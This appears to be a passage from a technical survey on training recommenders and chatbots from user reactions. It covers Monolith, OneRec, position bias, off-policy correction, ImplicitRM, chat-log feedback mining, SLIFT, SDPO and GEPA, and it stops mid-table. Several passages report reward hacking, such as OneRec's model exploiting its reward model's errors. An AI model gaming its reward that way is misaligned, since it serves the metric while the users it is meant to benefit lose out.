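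The OneRec-V2 report argues that using real reactions as the reward, instead of a reward model's predictions, avoids reward hacking. This does remove one source of error, the reward model itself. *OneBar* (2026), which describes a system that suggests searches to people watching videos, warns that a reward model trained on behaviour logs can inherit their biases and that the recommender can then exploit the reward model's mistakes. But real watch time can also rise for reasons that don't benefit the viewer, and the company then rewards the wrong thing even though its measurements are accurate.

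### Training on a live stream

*Monolith* (Liu, Zou and colleagues, 2022) describes how ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, trains recommenders in near real time. For each request, the system logs information about the user and the items under a unique key. The user's click or like arrives later in a separate log, and a program uses the key to join the two into a training example. Some actions, such as buying a recommended product, come days later, so the program keeps recent records in memory and older ones on disk.

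Showings without a click far outnumber those with one, so Monolith trains on only a sample of the unclicked ones and corrects for the sampling later. Suppose 1% of 100,000 showings lead to a click, and the system keeps all 1,000 clicks but only a tenth of the other 99,000 showings. Clicks then make up 9.2% of the data, and the model learns click odds that are ten times too high. Dividing the predicted odds by ten brings the estimate back to 1%.

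The full model takes up several terabytes, too much to copy to the live servers every minute. Most of it is lists of numbers for individual users and items, and only a small fraction of these lists change in a given minute. Monolith sends only the changed lists every minute, about 400 megabytes if 100,000 have changed, and updates the rest of the network once a day.

To measure the benefit of faster updates, Liu, Zou and colleagues trained a model on five days of public advertising data and tested it on the next two. They scored it by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random clicked advert above a random unclicked one. A model that stopped learning after day five scored about 79.4%. Updating it every five hours raised this to 79.66%, and every half hour to 79.80%. In a live test on one of ByteDance's advertising models, continuous training improved AUC by 14% to 18% over batch training.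 The much larger gain may partly reflect how out of date the batch model was, which the paper does not report. Neither test measured whether people were better off.

These results bear on whether usage data gives a firm a lasting lead. People's interests change quickly, so old logs lose value and a steady supply of new ones matters more. A firm may also need less data than the totals suggest. OneRec trains on about 18 billion examples a day, and its predictions improved rapidly over roughly the first 10 billion and slowly beyond 100 billion. Kuaishou collects 10 billion examples in about 13 hours. A rival with a tenth of its traffic would need less than six days, although it would always have less data from the past hour.

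### Position bias

People see the top of a page more often than the bottom, so an item's position affects how many clicks it gets, whatever its quality. Suppose an app shows video A at the top of a page 1,000 times and gets 30 clicks, and shows video B in fifth place 1,000 times and gets 12. A model that treats clicks as labels will learn that A is 2.5 times as good. But if everyone sees the top item and only 20% of people look as far as fifth place, people saw B only about 200 times. They clicked on it 6% of the times they saw it (12/200), compared with 3% for A.

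Inverse propensity weighting builds this correction into training. It weights each click by 1 divided by the propensity, which is the chance that a user sees the item. If users see the item in fifth place one time in five, a click on it counts as five.

The result depends heavily on the estimate of how many people looked at each position. If 40% of people had looked at fifth place, B's click rate would be 3%, the same as A's. A company can estimate this share by swapping items between positions at random. If the same items get five clicks at the top for every one in fifth place, people presumably see fifth place about a fifth as often as the top. This assumes that every item loses the same share of its clicks when it moves down the page. If a famous brand keeps most of its clicks in fifth place while an unknown one loses nearly all of them, a single estimate would be wrong for both.

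Estimates are also unstable when the propensity, or chance that a person sees an item, is low. If only 1% of people see an item, each click gets a weight of 100. After 1,000 showings, a second click would raise the estimated click rate from 10% to 20%. Engineers often cap the weights, which makes the estimates steadier but leaves some position bias. Web search has the same problem. Its click data may also be a source of market power.

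### Learning from an older policy

An app that fills the screen with one video at a time avoids most position bias, because it can record which video the user saw. But it still has no reactions to the videos that the previous version of the recommender didn't select.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a simulation from research on YouTube's recommender that shows how an old recommendation policy's choices can distort the training of a new one. Ten items have rewards from 1 to 10, and the old policy shows the worst item ten times as often as the best. Without a correction, a new policy trained on the logs shows each item in proportion to its reward multiplied by how often the old policy showed it. The best item (10 × 1) is then shown only as often as the worst (1 × 10), and the items in the middle are shown most.

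Off-policy correction weights each record by how much more or less likely the new policy is to make the same choice:

weight = π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)

Here x is the situation and a is the item shown. If the old policy showed an item 3% of the time and the new one would show it 30% of the time, that record is counted ten times. In the simulation, this correction led the new policy to the best item.

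The weights vary widely when the reward depends on a whole session, because the ratios for the individual choices are multiplied together. A session of five choices gets a weight of 32 if the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to make each choice, and 1/32 if it is half as likely, so a few sessions can dominate the training. The formula in *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) uses an estimate of the old policy's probabilities, which adds another source of error.

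The standard correction has a further drawback for feeds, which show several items at once. In a second simulation, one item had a reward of 10, another 9 and the rest 1. With the standard correction, the new policy put almost all its probability on the best item. With a version designed for two slots, it split the probability roughly 60 to 40 between the top two.

Reweighting can't help with items that the old policy never showed, because those items have no records. A platform therefore has to show some items that it doesn't expect to do best, which is called exploration. Users get a worse recommendation whenever the untested item turns out to be worse than the one it replaced, and each item needs many showings. After 1,000 showings, an estimated click rate of 3% still has a typical error of about half a percentage point. A platform that makes a million recommendations a day and uses 1%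 of them for exploration can test ten new items a day with 1,000 showings each, while one that makes a billion can test 10,000. This is one way more usage could give a firm an advantage, although a larger platform usually has more new items to test as well.

Platforms can explore without picking items entirely at random. Bekavac and Mayer found an option in X's code that slightly changes the ranking weights for each user each day, which would vary what people see while keeping most of the ranking intact. The option is off by default.

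OneRec learns partly from a reward model's scores instead of users' reactions. It gives each video a three-part code and predicts the next code much as a language model predicts the next piece of text. It first trains on videos that Kuaishou's earlier recommender had shown, but the team says this alone keeps it from surpassing that recommender. So for a random 1% of the users in its training data, OneRec also generates 512 candidates per user and learns from the reward model's scores for them, without anyone having to watch them. However, the reward model learned from reactions to videos people had seen, so its scores for unfamiliar videos are partly guesswork.

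After this training, more than half of the generated codes matched no real video, until the team added a separate reward for valid codes. When the team drew candidates from the current version of the model instead of an older one, the predicted reward rose by over 5%, but the gain in time spent in the app over the existing recommender only rose from 1.51% to 1.56%. The team attributes this to slight reward hacking.

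The reward model was still useful. In a one-week A/B test, OneRec alone roughly matched the existing recommender on time spent in the main app. Letting the reward model make the final selection raised time spent by 0.54%.

*TAGR* (2026) describes Kuaishou's live-stream advertising system, which updates both the recommender and its reward model from the same stream of user reactions. This keeps both models up to date, but neither gets feedback on anything the system doesn't show, which can narrow the recommendations over many rounds.

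### Missing negatives, from feeds to chatbots

A missing click doesn't show that a user disliked an item, even if they saw it, because they may have learned enough from the title alone. A model that treats every missing click as a dislike will learn to avoid some items that people wanted. Blocking an author is a much clearer negative signal, but it is an extreme reaction and provides little information about which posts users found merely dull.

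If the same share of satisfied users always clicked, dividing the overall click rate by that share would estimate how many users are satisfied. For example, if 30% of the people who like a video click on it and 12% of all viewers click, then about 40% of viewers like it. Many methods for learning from data without clear negatives make this kind of assumption. It is doubtful for chatbots, because people often copy a good factual answer into a document but seldom copy a friendly reply. The chance of a copy therefore depends on the type of conversation as well as the quality of the answer, much as the chance of a click depends on position.

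Wang and colleagues designed ImplicitRM to train a reward model despite both problems. It builds on their formula for copying, in which a user copies an answer only if they like it and are inclined to act. These two conditions divide all answers into four groups.

| Group | User likes the answer | User is disposed to act | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Copied |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | Not copied |
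| Positive and passive | Yes | No | Not copied |
| Negative and passive | No | No | Not copied |

For each uncopied answer, ImplicitRM estimates the probabilities of the three groups that end without a copy. If p is the chance that the user likes an answer and t is the chance that the user is disposed to act, the probability that an uncopied answer was liked is

p(1 − t) / (1 − pt)

Suppose a user has a 60% chance of liking a factual answer (p = 0.6) and, if they like it, an 80% chance of copying it (t = 0.8). If they don't copy it, the chance that they liked it falls to 0.12/0.52, or 23%. For a casual reply with the same p but t = 0.1, the chance falls only slightly, to 0.54/0.94, or 57%. In training, the factual answer then counts as 23% positive and 77% negative, and the casual reply as 57% positive and 43% negative.

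One small network estimates p and another estimates t, both using a language model's representation of the prompt and answer. Training alternates between computing the group probabilities from the current estimates and updating the two networks to fit them. Wang and colleagues prove that the loss is unbiased, meaning that on average it equals the loss computed from everyone's true preferences. But the proof assumes that the group probabilities are correct, and these are hard to learn from copies alone, because a copy rate of 12% fits p = 0.6 and t = 0.2 just as well as p = 0.3 and t = 0.4.

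Wang and colleagues used three public datasets in which every answer already had a rating. They converted the ratings into likes and dislikes, simulated which answers users would copy, and tested whether reward models could recover the original labels. The table gives R², the share of the variation in those labels that each model explained.

| Dataset | Treating uncopied answers as disliked | Best existing method | ImplicitRM |
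|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating every uncopied answer as disliked, which several older methods also do. ImplicitRM scored only 0.03 to 0.05 higher than the best of them. Inverse propensity weighting alone scored 0.06 on HelpSteer, worse than no correction, because it still counted uncopied answers as disliked. Correcting for missing negatives mattered most when copies were rare. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's lead over the uncorrected model was about 0.65 when users copied a tenth of the answers they liked, and about 0.10 when they copied nine tenths.

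Wang and colleagues then used the reward models to train two small language models to refuse harmful requests. On HarmBench, a set of such requests, one of the language models gave safe responses 93% of the time when trained with ImplicitRM, compared with 84% with the uncorrected reward model and 91% with the best alternative. Another AI model judged whether the responses were safe.

The simulation is much simpler than real use. Whether a simulated user copies an answer depends only on whether the user likes it, and the program then randomly hides or reveals copies to reach a chosen rate. Liked factual answers and liked casual replies are therefore equally likely to be copied, so the experiments don't really test the case that motivated the method. ImplicitRM does get worse when Wang and colleagues freeze its estimate of t, but an estimate frozen before training could do harm even if the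 true value of t never varied.

The copying was simulated without real users, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback. The method also assumes that people copy only answers they like, although Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some positive signals are accidental. A programmer might also copy broken code from a chatbot to ask a colleague what is wrong with it.

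## Experiments on recorded conversations

The tests of ImplicitRM simulated which answers users would copy. Public chat logs contain real reactions, because people often respond to an answer in their next message without being asked for feedback. Researchers have mined two large collections, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, for these reactions.

### Two public collections

For WildChat, researchers offered free access to ChatGPT to people who agreed to share their conversations. *WildChat* (2024) describes one million conversations with over 2.5 million exchanges. The site needed no account and didn't have ChatGPT's usual limits on use. *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests that this may have attracted people on low incomes, people in countries where ChatGPT is banned, and people who wanted to try explicit or prohibited requests. *Trust No Bot* (2024) also warns that this setup may encourage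 sensitive or disallowed tasks.

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared a later release of WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 randomly sampled users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot. They excluded WildChat conversations from September 2024 onwards because so many of the prompts followed identical templates, probably because programs had sent them. The remaining WildChat users resembled Copilot's most active users more than its occasional ones. Practice doesn't seem to explain the difference between active and occasional users, since Copilot's most active users already behaved differently in their first conversations. Feedback from WildChat may therefore be a poor guide to what occasional users want.

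LMSYS-Chat-1M contains a million conversations with 25 models. Liu and colleagues write in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* that it comes from Chatbot Arena, a site people visit to compare models. Its conversations are shorter than WildChat's and include more odd or poorly defined tasks. Some users may also complain to test how the model reacts.

### Kinds of feedback

In *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend sort follow-up messages into five kinds. One of the researchers read the first 300 LMSYS conversations that had a follow-up and excluded those that were offensive or not in English. Of the remaining 223 conversations, 77 contained a total of 101 instances of feedback. The examples in the table are written for an imagined user who has asked for a vegetarian dinner recipe.

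| Kind | Example | Instances | What it tells a developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | "I need a dinner recipe without meat" | 37 | The answer missed the point, but not how |
| Correction | "No, chicken stock isn't vegetarian" | 18 | What to change |
| Complaint | "That's wrong" | 13 | Only that something is wrong |
| Request for clarification | "How long do I bake it?" | 24 | What the answer may have left out |
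| Praise | "Great, thank you" | 9 | The answer was acceptable |

Reading a million conversations by hand is impractical, so the researchers gave these definitions to a language model and asked it to find the feedback. It flagged 134 passages in the hand-labelled sample, and 58 of them matched the human labels. When the prompt left out the definitions and asked only for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction, the model flagged 693 passages, and none matched.

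The model extracted 173,859 examples from the whole collection, with about 15 negative ones for each positive one. If the error rate in the sample holds throughout, a human would count only about 75,000 of them as feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues consider many of the mistakes debatable, since a new question can also be a sign that the last answer was incomplete. Liu and colleagues wrote a better prompt, but it still found only 36% of the messages with feedback when they tested it on every message in full conversations.

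### From a message to a training example

The simplest approach is to train a model to imitate the answers that users praised. Don-Yehiya and colleagues did this with 8,448 answers and three small pretrained models not yet trained for conversation. A human annotator preferred the fine-tuned models' answers to the original models' answers between 69% and 82% of the time. Also training on answers that drew complaints, using KTO, the method for unpaired good and bad labels, raised the largest model's win rate from 78% to 79%, with GPT-4 as the judge.

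Praise is scarce, so other researchers use complaints to produce better answers. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 look for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction in WildChat. After a complaint, GPT-4 summarised what the user wanted, such as a shorter answer, and wrote a new answer with that summary as its system prompt. The researchers also instructed GPT-4 to keep its answers safe, because some users had asked for harmful content. They then paired each new answer with the original and marked the new one as preferred. They trained three small models on the resulting 20,281 pairs, first to imitate the preferred answers and then with DPO.

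*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) introduces Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI), which also uses the user's history. A language model first summarises up to five of the user's preferences from past messages. RLHI then creates preference pairs in two ways. If the user complained, the model rewrites its answer, and training favours the rewrite over the original. If there was no follow-up, the model writes 64 answers, and a reward model given the summary picks the best and the worst. A user's past requests for statistics, for example, can therefore influence training on a later request that the user didn't follow up. In both cases, RLHI trains the model with DPO and gives it the summary alongside the conversation.

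The first version of RLHI used data from 1,268 users. When Jin and colleagues took the same amount of data from only ten users, the model did worse. If this holds for commercial products, a firm with many users could train a better model than a firm with a few very active users, even if their logs were equally large.

### How much the feedback adds

Small models usually improve when they train on good answers, whether or not users influenced those answers. To measure what user feedback adds, researchers need to compare a model trained with it to one trained similarly without it. Four of the studies include such a comparison.

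Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained a second model on randomly chosen chats. Shi and colleagues used questions from the UltraFeedback dataset and had GPT-4 write two answers to each and choose the better one. Jin and colleagues had the model rewrite its answers without seeing the complaints. Liu and colleagues had a stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, answer the prompts that had led to complaints, with or without seeing the follow-up, and trained smaller models to imitate its answers.

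| Study and test | Before training | Trained without the feedback | Trained with the feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues, win rate over the untrained model | – | 75% | 78% |
| Shi and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2, Phi 3 model | 24.3% | 32.5% | 34.9% |
| Shi and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2, Qwen 2 model | 28.7% | 40.6% | 39.4% |
| Jin and colleagues, AI judge imitating the user | 32.5% | 46.3% | 52.0% |
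| Jin and colleagues, AlpacaEval 2 | 20.9% | 34.7% | 35.2% |
| Liu and colleagues, MT-Bench, Vicuna model | 6.09 | 6.38 | 6.86 |
| Liu and colleagues, WildBench, Vicuna model | 26.0 | 28.0 | 23.4 |

AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with a reference model's on 805 general questions. MT-Bench has 80 short questions, while WildBench has much longer ones from real users. AI judges produced all the scores in the table.

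In most rows, the extra training accounts for more of the improvement than the feedback does. Phi 3 gained 8.2 points from training on GPT-4's answers to ordinary questions and 2.4 more when users' complaints shaped the data. For Qwen 2, using the complaints made the result slightly worse.

RLHI's gains also depend heavily on a filter. A reward model discarded rewrites that it scored below the original answer, and so strongly influenced which of the users' complaints the model learned from. Other rules removed prompts that looked poor. On the test with the imitated user, the score rose by 23.4 points with the filter and by 2.5 without it.

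### When a follow-up changes the request

Liu and colleagues found that using the content of complaints helped on short questions but hurt on long ones. They suggest that the targeted answers may help only with easier tasks, or that training may teach a model to guess at unstated wishes, which is harmful when a long prompt already says what the user wants.

Another of their experiments supports the second explanation. They used a reward model to compare the answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with and without seeing the follow-up. On WildChat, the answers written with the follow-up won 9% of the time when the reward model was given only the original request, and 44% of the time when it was given the follow-up too. Many follow-ups had evidently added something that was not in the original request, so training on that request with the later answer teaches a model to add things nobody has asked for.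 Since 44% is still less than half, seeing the user's complaint did not improve GPT-4o-mini's answers by this measure.

In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) try to solve this problem by separating the points in a user's follow-up message before training. Suppose a user asks for a 100-word summary of a report and then replies, "That's 200 words. Use bullet points. And will it rain tomorrow?" The comment about length is a correction, because every valid answer to the original request had to meet the limit. The request for bullet points is a preference, because a valid answer didn't need them. The question about rain is a new request, unrelated to the summary.

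Their method, SLIFT, expresses the distinction with sets. V(x) is the set of all fully valid answers to request x, and V(x; c) is the subset that also satisfies point c of the follow-up.

c is a correction if V(x; c) = V(x)
c is a preference if V(x; c) contains some, but not all, of the answers in V(x)

SLIFT ignores new requests and anything unclear or contradictory. It then trains two small sets of added weights, leaving the original model unchanged. The first set uses self-distillation to teach the model to answer by default as it would with the corrections in its prompt. The second learns to decide, given a request and a draft answer, whether to leave the draft alone or suggest a change.

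Qwen3-8B classified the points users made in 15,000 real examples from WildChat as corrections (19%), preferences (43%) or unusable (38%). By this classification, only the corrections justified changing the model's default behaviour for everyone.

Training on these examples with SLIFT raised the model's score on IFEval, a test of instructions that a program can check, from 82.6% to 86.4%. Imitation of improved answers lowered it to 81.8%, DPO to 82.0%, and self-distillation from the whole follow-up to 79.8%. These three methods also scored below the untrained model on three other tests, and the same happened with a second model. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to imitation and DPO, since Li and colleagues trained them for up to four times as many passes through the data and with a learning rate 25 times SLIFT's, and a high learning rate can damage a model by itself. Self-distillation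 did worst with a lower learning rate than SLIFT's, so a high learning rate can't explain its result.

SLIFT also needs to learn when not to act on a preference. When Li and colleagues trained the second set of weights only on cases that called for a change, the IFEval score fell to 72%, well below the untrained model's score. They didn't run SLIFT on rewrites made without users' feedback, so it is unclear how much of its overall gain comes from what users wrote.

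### Prompts, users and judges

Differences in prompt quality may explain part of the disagreement between studies. Liu and colleagues scored prompts on qualities such as specificity and complexity. On LMSYS, prompts whose answers drew praise averaged 0.18, compared with 0.31 for random prompts. On WildChat, they averaged 0.33, slightly above random prompts. They also trained two models with KTO on raw praise and complaints, and both models did better on both benchmarks with the WildChat data than with the LMSYS data. This fits the idea that praise is more useful when it follows a sensible request, but the two collections also differ in other ways, including which models wrote the answers.

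Simulated users give much clearer feedback than real ones. Li and colleagues had an AI judge check whether each first follow-up was relevant, identified a problem, and was specific enough to act on. Simulated feedback passed 97% of the time and real feedback 50%. The gap barely narrowed when the simulated and real conversations were matched by kind of task. RLHI's mathematics experiment also used simulated users, who told the model the first wrong step in its solution. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5% to 31.8%. But human annotators had already checked every step, and a student asking a chatbot for help often couldn't find the mistake.

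The results also depend on the judge. In the table, using complaints added 5.7 points to RLHI's score when the judge considered the individual user's preferences, but only 0.5 on AlpacaEval 2. Follow-ups may mostly teach a model what particular people like, which a general benchmark hardly measures. Similarly, Llama 3 trained on *WildFeedback*'s pairs beat the version trained on UltraFeedback in 45.5% of comparisons, and in 50.8% when the judge received a checklist of the user's wishes. However, GPT-4 wrote the checklists in the same way as the summaries behind the training data, so the model may partly have learned GPT-4's interpretation of users.

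Only a few of these tests used human judges. Ten people compared answers from the two versions of RLHI with the untrained model's answers and preferred RLHI's 73% and 74% of the time, but they did not compare them with answers from a model trained without complaints. The person who had complained did not see the new answer in any of the studies.

Feedback on the current model's own answers (on-policy feedback) should in theory work best, but public logs contain older models' answers. Jin and colleagues replaced ChatGPT's answers with ones from the Llama model they were training, but had to keep the users' original follow-ups. Some complaints may therefore describe faults the new answers didn't have.

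The experiments that come closest to testing this have mixed results. Shi and colleagues made a second set of pairs in which the model in training wrote both answers. On AlpacaEval 2, Qwen 2 did better with these pairs than with GPT-4's (42.6% against 39.4%), while Phi 3 and Llama 3 did worse. GPT-4 is a better writer than these small models, which may hide any benefit of using their own answers. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on half of a set of simulated conversations, then collected new feedback on the updated model's answers to the other half. SLIFT's score rose from 49.2 to 53.1 after the first round and 54.9 after the second, but training once on feedback about the original model's answers to the whole set gave 55.9. Imitation did slightly better with two rounds than with one (50.1 against 48.6).

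### Users who leave without a word

About two thirds of the LMSYS conversations end after a single answer, with nothing in the log to show whether the user was satisfied. Jin and colleagues found that praise makes up only 1.25% of users' messages in WildChat.

Suppose 1,000 people each get an answer and 800 are satisfied. If 2% of the satisfied users say thank you and 30% of the others complain, the log contains 16 thanks and 60 complaints. Almost 80% of the feedback is then negative, even though 80% of the users were satisfied.

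Training on such a log can still teach a model to fix the faults people complain about. Using the log to judge whether a new version is better is riskier. Suppose the next version disappoints 300 people instead of 200, but its answers are so unhelpful that only 15% of them complain instead of 30%. Complaints fall from 60 to 45, and the worse version appears to be an improvement. A company can at least check whether its users come back. In WildChat, researchers can link one person's conversations only through a hashed IP address, which may change or belong to several people.

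## Prompting compared with training on feedback

A user who finds a chatbot's answers too long can shorten them immediately by adding "keep it under 100 words" to the prompt, without waiting for the company to learn from complaints. Researchers call a model's ability to adapt to its prompt in-context learning. But if the answers become too short to be useful, they will stay that way until someone rewrites the instruction. In a learning loop, the product records the user's reaction and uses it to change something that affects later conversations, such as the model's weights or text that the company adds to later prompts.

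### Four routes to shorter answers

The simplest method is for the user to type the instruction in each new conversation. A product with a memory feature instead stores a note such as "prefers short answers" and adds it to later prompts. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) names the coding agents Claude Code and Codex as tools that rely heavily on memories.

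A product can also store the user's past conversations and search them for relevant passages. This needs no training, but *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?* (2026) points out that delay and limited prompt length constrain it. *PRIME* (2025) found that using a person's latest interactions often predicted their behaviour better, and faster, than searching for the most similar ones.

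A third approach is to train a small set of extra weights for one user. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves a model's original weight matrix unchanged and adds the product of two much smaller matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, the smaller matrices could be 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096. Together they have about 65,500 weights, or 0.4% as many. In *PRIME*'s experiments, memory stored in weights generally performed better than memory stored as text.

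Adapting a model to one person is difficult because one person provides little data. *Rethinking Memory in LLM based Agents* (2025) lists privacy and changing preferences as further obstacles. *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) describes a compromise in which each user has only a small table of numbers. A network trained once on many users converts the table into extra input for an unchanged model, so personal adaptation can also draw on other people's data.

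Finally, the company can retrain the model, which changes it for everyone, including people who like long answers. But training on pooled feedback can also teach the model a subtler rule that few users would think to write down, such as giving short answers to factual questions and longer ones to requests for advice.

| | Prompt | Stored memory | Weights for one user | Retraining for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
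| Information used | What the user can put into words | Notes or passages from the user's history | The user's own reactions, sometimes with other people's data | Reactions from many users |
| How long it lasts | One conversation | Until someone edits or deletes it | Until the company retrains or removes the weights, or changes the main model | Until a later version changes it |
| Who benefits | The user | The user | The user | Everyone who shares the preference |
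| Main cost | The user's effort and a little extra text | Searching and processing more text for every answer | Training and storing weights for each user | A large training run and tests before release |
| Undoing an error | Rewrite the instruction | Edit the note | Remove the user's weights | Restore an earlier version or train again |

Adding a user's history to prompts takes extra computation with every message. If a product adds 2,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of history to each of 30 messages a day, the model processes 60,000 extra tokens a day for that user. Retraining takes far more computation at the start but adds nothing to later prompts. A memory or a set of personal weights usually stays with one company, which can make it hard for the user to switch.

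### Turning the next message into a training signal

*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (Kleine Buening, Hübotter et al., 2026) uses in-context learning to determine how to update the model's weights. Its method, self-distillation policy optimization (SDPO), needs only the conversation so far, the model's answer and the user's next message.

The training program has the model score the same answer twice. It first records the probability of each token given the conversation. It then adds the user's next message to the prompt, with a note that this is a future message to use as guidance, and records the probabilities again. The training signal for token i is the change in its log-probability:

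A_i = log[π(y_i | x, o, y_<i) / π(y_i | x, y_<i)]

Here y_<i is the part of the answer before token i. A positive signal makes the token more likely in similar future situations where no follow-up is available, and a negative signal makes it less likely. In effect, the model learns to answer without the extra information more as it would with it. The method needs no separate reward model or second answer from the model.

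In one of the paper's examples, a user asks whether water is wet and wants only YES or NO. The model answers "YES, water is wet" and the user replies, "I said YES or NO only." Suppose the comma after YES had a 60% chance at first and a 3% chance once the reply is in the prompt. The comma's training signal is ln(0.03/0.60) = −3.0, so training strongly discourages it. If the chance of YES rises from 90% to 95%, its signal is only +0.05. A thumbs-down would apply to the whole answer, including the correct first word.

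Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, under idealised assumptions, this training raises the reward the user has in mind. By Bayes' rule, the log ratio for a whole answer equals log[p(o | x, y) / p(o | x)], which is high when the user's message is more likely after this answer than in general. The proof assumes that people tend to send messages that go with a high reward. Complaints don't fit this assumption well. People say "I said YES or NO only" mostly after wordy answers, so strictly following Bayes' rule would make the wordy answer more likely. The method presumably works on complaints because the added note presents the message as guidance for a better answer.

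The main experiment used *WildFeedback*, the selection of WildChat conversations described in the previous section. Removing conversations without a follow-up left about 14,000 conversations and 50,000 answers that were followed by another message. The table gives each model's scores before and after training. Arena-Hard's hard prompts are mostly mathematics and coding, and MMLU-Pro tests knowledge.

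| Model | AlpacaEval 2 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 13.7 → 16.2 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, unfiltered WildChat | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 13.7 → 14.0 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 8.0 → 7.9 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Olmo3-7B after imitation training | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 1.4 → 1.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
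| Olmo3-7B after DPO | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 8.2 → 10.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |

Most of the gains are small. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 questions, so a score near 50% has a standard error of up to 1.8 points, and the Olmo models' gains there could be due to chance. Qwen3-4B's gain of 8.2 points is much less likely to be due to chance, but the model got slightly worse at mathematics and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that smaller models interpret follow-ups less reliably.

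Copying the logged answers doesn't explain the improvement. When the team trained Qwen3-4B to imitate those answers, many of which came from older models, its AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 37.9 to 18.9. Unrelated follow-ups also produced signals close to zero in a set of examples. But the team didn't train a model on mismatched follow-ups, and doing so would have measured more directly how much the users' messages contributed.

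In Li and colleagues' SLIFT experiments, by contrast, Qwen3-8B's IFEval score fell after self-distillation from whole follow-ups. Data filtering can't fully explain the difference, because Kleine Buening and colleagues still saw a small gain on unfiltered conversations. The method is probably sensitive to training details.

*Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (2026) extends the idea to agents that take many steps. Its method condenses what happened later into short feedback on each step, and matches or beats a standard reinforcement learning method with one eighth as many practice runs.

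### Training against telling

Kleine Buening and colleagues also compared training on feedback with prompting. Qwen3-4B summarised posts for a simulated user who liked concise, casual and beginner-friendly writing. Another model, Qwen3-8B, played the user, commented on each summary and judged the results. The trained model's summaries beat the original model's more than 85% of the time after training on 50 comments, and more than 95% after 200. The trained model did as well as, and in some cases better than, the original model with a full description of the user's taste in its prompt.

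For a preference this easy to describe, a sentence in the prompt gives roughly the same benefit as training, starting with the first answer. Training has the advantage when the user doesn't know what to ask for or never bothers to write it. The trained model also adapted soon after the simulated user's preference switched to its opposite, which happened after 250 comments. In another test, Qwen3-8B learned three compatible preferences one after another, with 500 comments for each, and kept the earlier ones.

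These conditions were favourable because the simulated user commented only on the style in its profile, and the judge had the same profile and instructions to ignore factual accuracy. The test therefore can't show whether shorter summaries left out something important. A real user can also push a model towards misleading or unsafe answers, and SDPO alone can't distinguish such feedback from a legitimate preference.

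### Facts, patterns and the place to put them

Two controlled studies gave models the same information either in a prompt or through fine-tuning (further training of an existing model). Neither study used user feedback, but both help explain when each approach should work.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) tested Gemini 1.5 Flash on short descriptions of invented celebrities. For one group, the name always came before the description, and the model had to pick the name that went with a description. It got almost none right after ordinary fine-tuning, but nearly all of them right when all the descriptions were in the prompt.

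The prompt's advantage was smaller when the facts belonged to a larger body of related knowledge, and it almost disappeared for categories about which the model had only one fact. Fine-tuning matched prompting, and sometimes beat it, when the researchers first had a model rephrase the data and draw conclusions from it, then added the results to the training examples. For the largest datasets, the researchers included only an eighth of the documents in the prompt, partly because longer prompts confused the models.

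Fine-tuning did better in the other study. In *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026) tested 18 open models on artificial languages made of strings of symbols that follow hidden rules. The models learned from up to 1,024 examples, then had to give correct new strings a higher probability than incorrect ones, some of which differed by only a few symbols. Fine-tuning usually did better on new strings from the same language, and the two approaches did equally well on languages with different rules. In-context learning results also varied much more with the choice of model, and even with which symbols the language used.

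A request for short answers resembles Lampinen and colleagues' facts, since the model has to apply one clear statement in many new situations. A million accepted and rejected code suggestions are more like Ghosh and colleagues' strings, because they contain a pattern that nobody has written down. They also wouldn't fit in a prompt.

### Prompts that learn

A company can also use feedback to improve a prompt automatically. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that runs a system on a few tasks and collects its scores along with written feedback, such as compiler errors. A language model reads the attempts and the feedback and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt does better on the same tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set and adds it to a pool. It picks the next prompt to revise from the prompts in the pool that have the best score on at least one task, so a prompt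 that is unusually good at one kind of problem can still be chosen.

The team compared GEPA with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that updates a model's weights based on its scores on several attempts at the same task. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per benchmark, while GEPA used between 1,839 and 7,051. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B as percentages.

| Benchmark | Original prompt | GRPO | GEPA |
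|---|---|---|---|
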